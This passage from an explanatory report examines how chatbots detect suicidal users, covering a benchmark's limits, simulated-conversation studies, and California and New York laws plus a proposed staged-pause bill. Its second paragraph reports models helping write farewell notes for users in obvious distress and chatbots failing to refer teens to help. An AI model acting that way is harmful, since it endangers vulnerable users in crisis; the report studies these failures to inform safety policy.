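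DistressBench can't measure false alarms because every conversation involves a user in distress, and a model that treated every remark as a crisis would lose few points. The users are invented, the resources are American, and longer replies tend to score higher. The score is only weakly related to whether clinicians said they would send the reply. The 35% figure is more reliable than the overall scores because it barely changed with the length of the reply, and clinicians' marks on a smaller set gave 38%.

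Other tests show that recognition depends on what the user asks for. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), the non-profit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations and found that leading models now encourage suicide far less often than earlier ones. But most would still help write a farewell note when the user's distress should have been obvious. A separate detector that reads the conversation might catch such a request even when the model treats it as a writing task. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes another test, in which researchers posed as teenagers dealing with self-harm, sexual assault or drug use. General chatbots failed to refer them to suitable help in about a quarter of conversations.

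### What the law requires

California and New York both require companion chatbots to respond to suicidal users, but neither state sets an acceptable rate of misses or false alarms. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which became law in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for handling suicidal content, including a notice that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Operators must publish details of the protocol and measure suicidal ideation with "evidence-based methods", which the law doesn't define. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation and a referral to crisis services.

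From July 2027, California operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. That figure will be hard to interpret without the number of users and the detector's precision and recall. In the illustrative example, the two detectors find the same 1.08 million people a week, but the one with 99% specificity issues nearly five times as many referrals as the other. A reader who saw only the referral counts might think the operator with the worse detector was doing more to help its users. The California Department of Public Health plans to use the reports to develop policy recommendations, and it could ask for the missing figures then.

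The California law gives operators a reason to favour recall. Anyone injured because an operator broke the law can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The family of someone the software missed could plausibly claim an injury, but a user who saw an unnecessary helpline notice probably couldn't. Whether a single miss breaks the law is less clear, because operators are required to maintain a protocol, and every protocol will miss someone. Courts would have to decide how many misses a protocol can allow and still meet that requirement.

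The US Food and Drug Administration has not settled the matter either. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed mental health devices based on generative AI in November 2025, but it can only advise the agency, not set binding limits.

A 2026 California bill, the PAUSE Act, would require chatbot operators to respond in stages to credible statements of intent to harm oneself or others (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 1988*, 2026). Operators would have to detect these statements by analysing their context rather than relying on keywords alone. The first statement would trigger a warning and a link to the 988 lifeline. After a second within 72 hours, the chatbot would stop replying until a human moderator had read the statement in context and recorded a decision.

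Requiring two statements would reduce false alarms, but by less than one might expect, because a user whose dark humour triggers one false alarm will probably trigger another. It would also miss anyone who writes about suicide only once. Some users would avoid repeating themselves because the first warning explains what happens after a second statement.

The committee's summary of the bill gives no time limit for the review, so the length of a pause would depend on staffing. Suppose 12,000 pauses begin each day and moderators can review 10,000. After five days, 10,000 people are waiting, and a newly paused user waits a full day for the chatbot to answer. Some of these people were flagged by mistake and have lost a tool they were using for something else. Others are in a crisis and have lost the one place where they were talking about it, though the screen shows a lifeline number. The operator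 could shorten the queue by hiring more moderators or by raising the alert threshold, which would miss more people in crisis.
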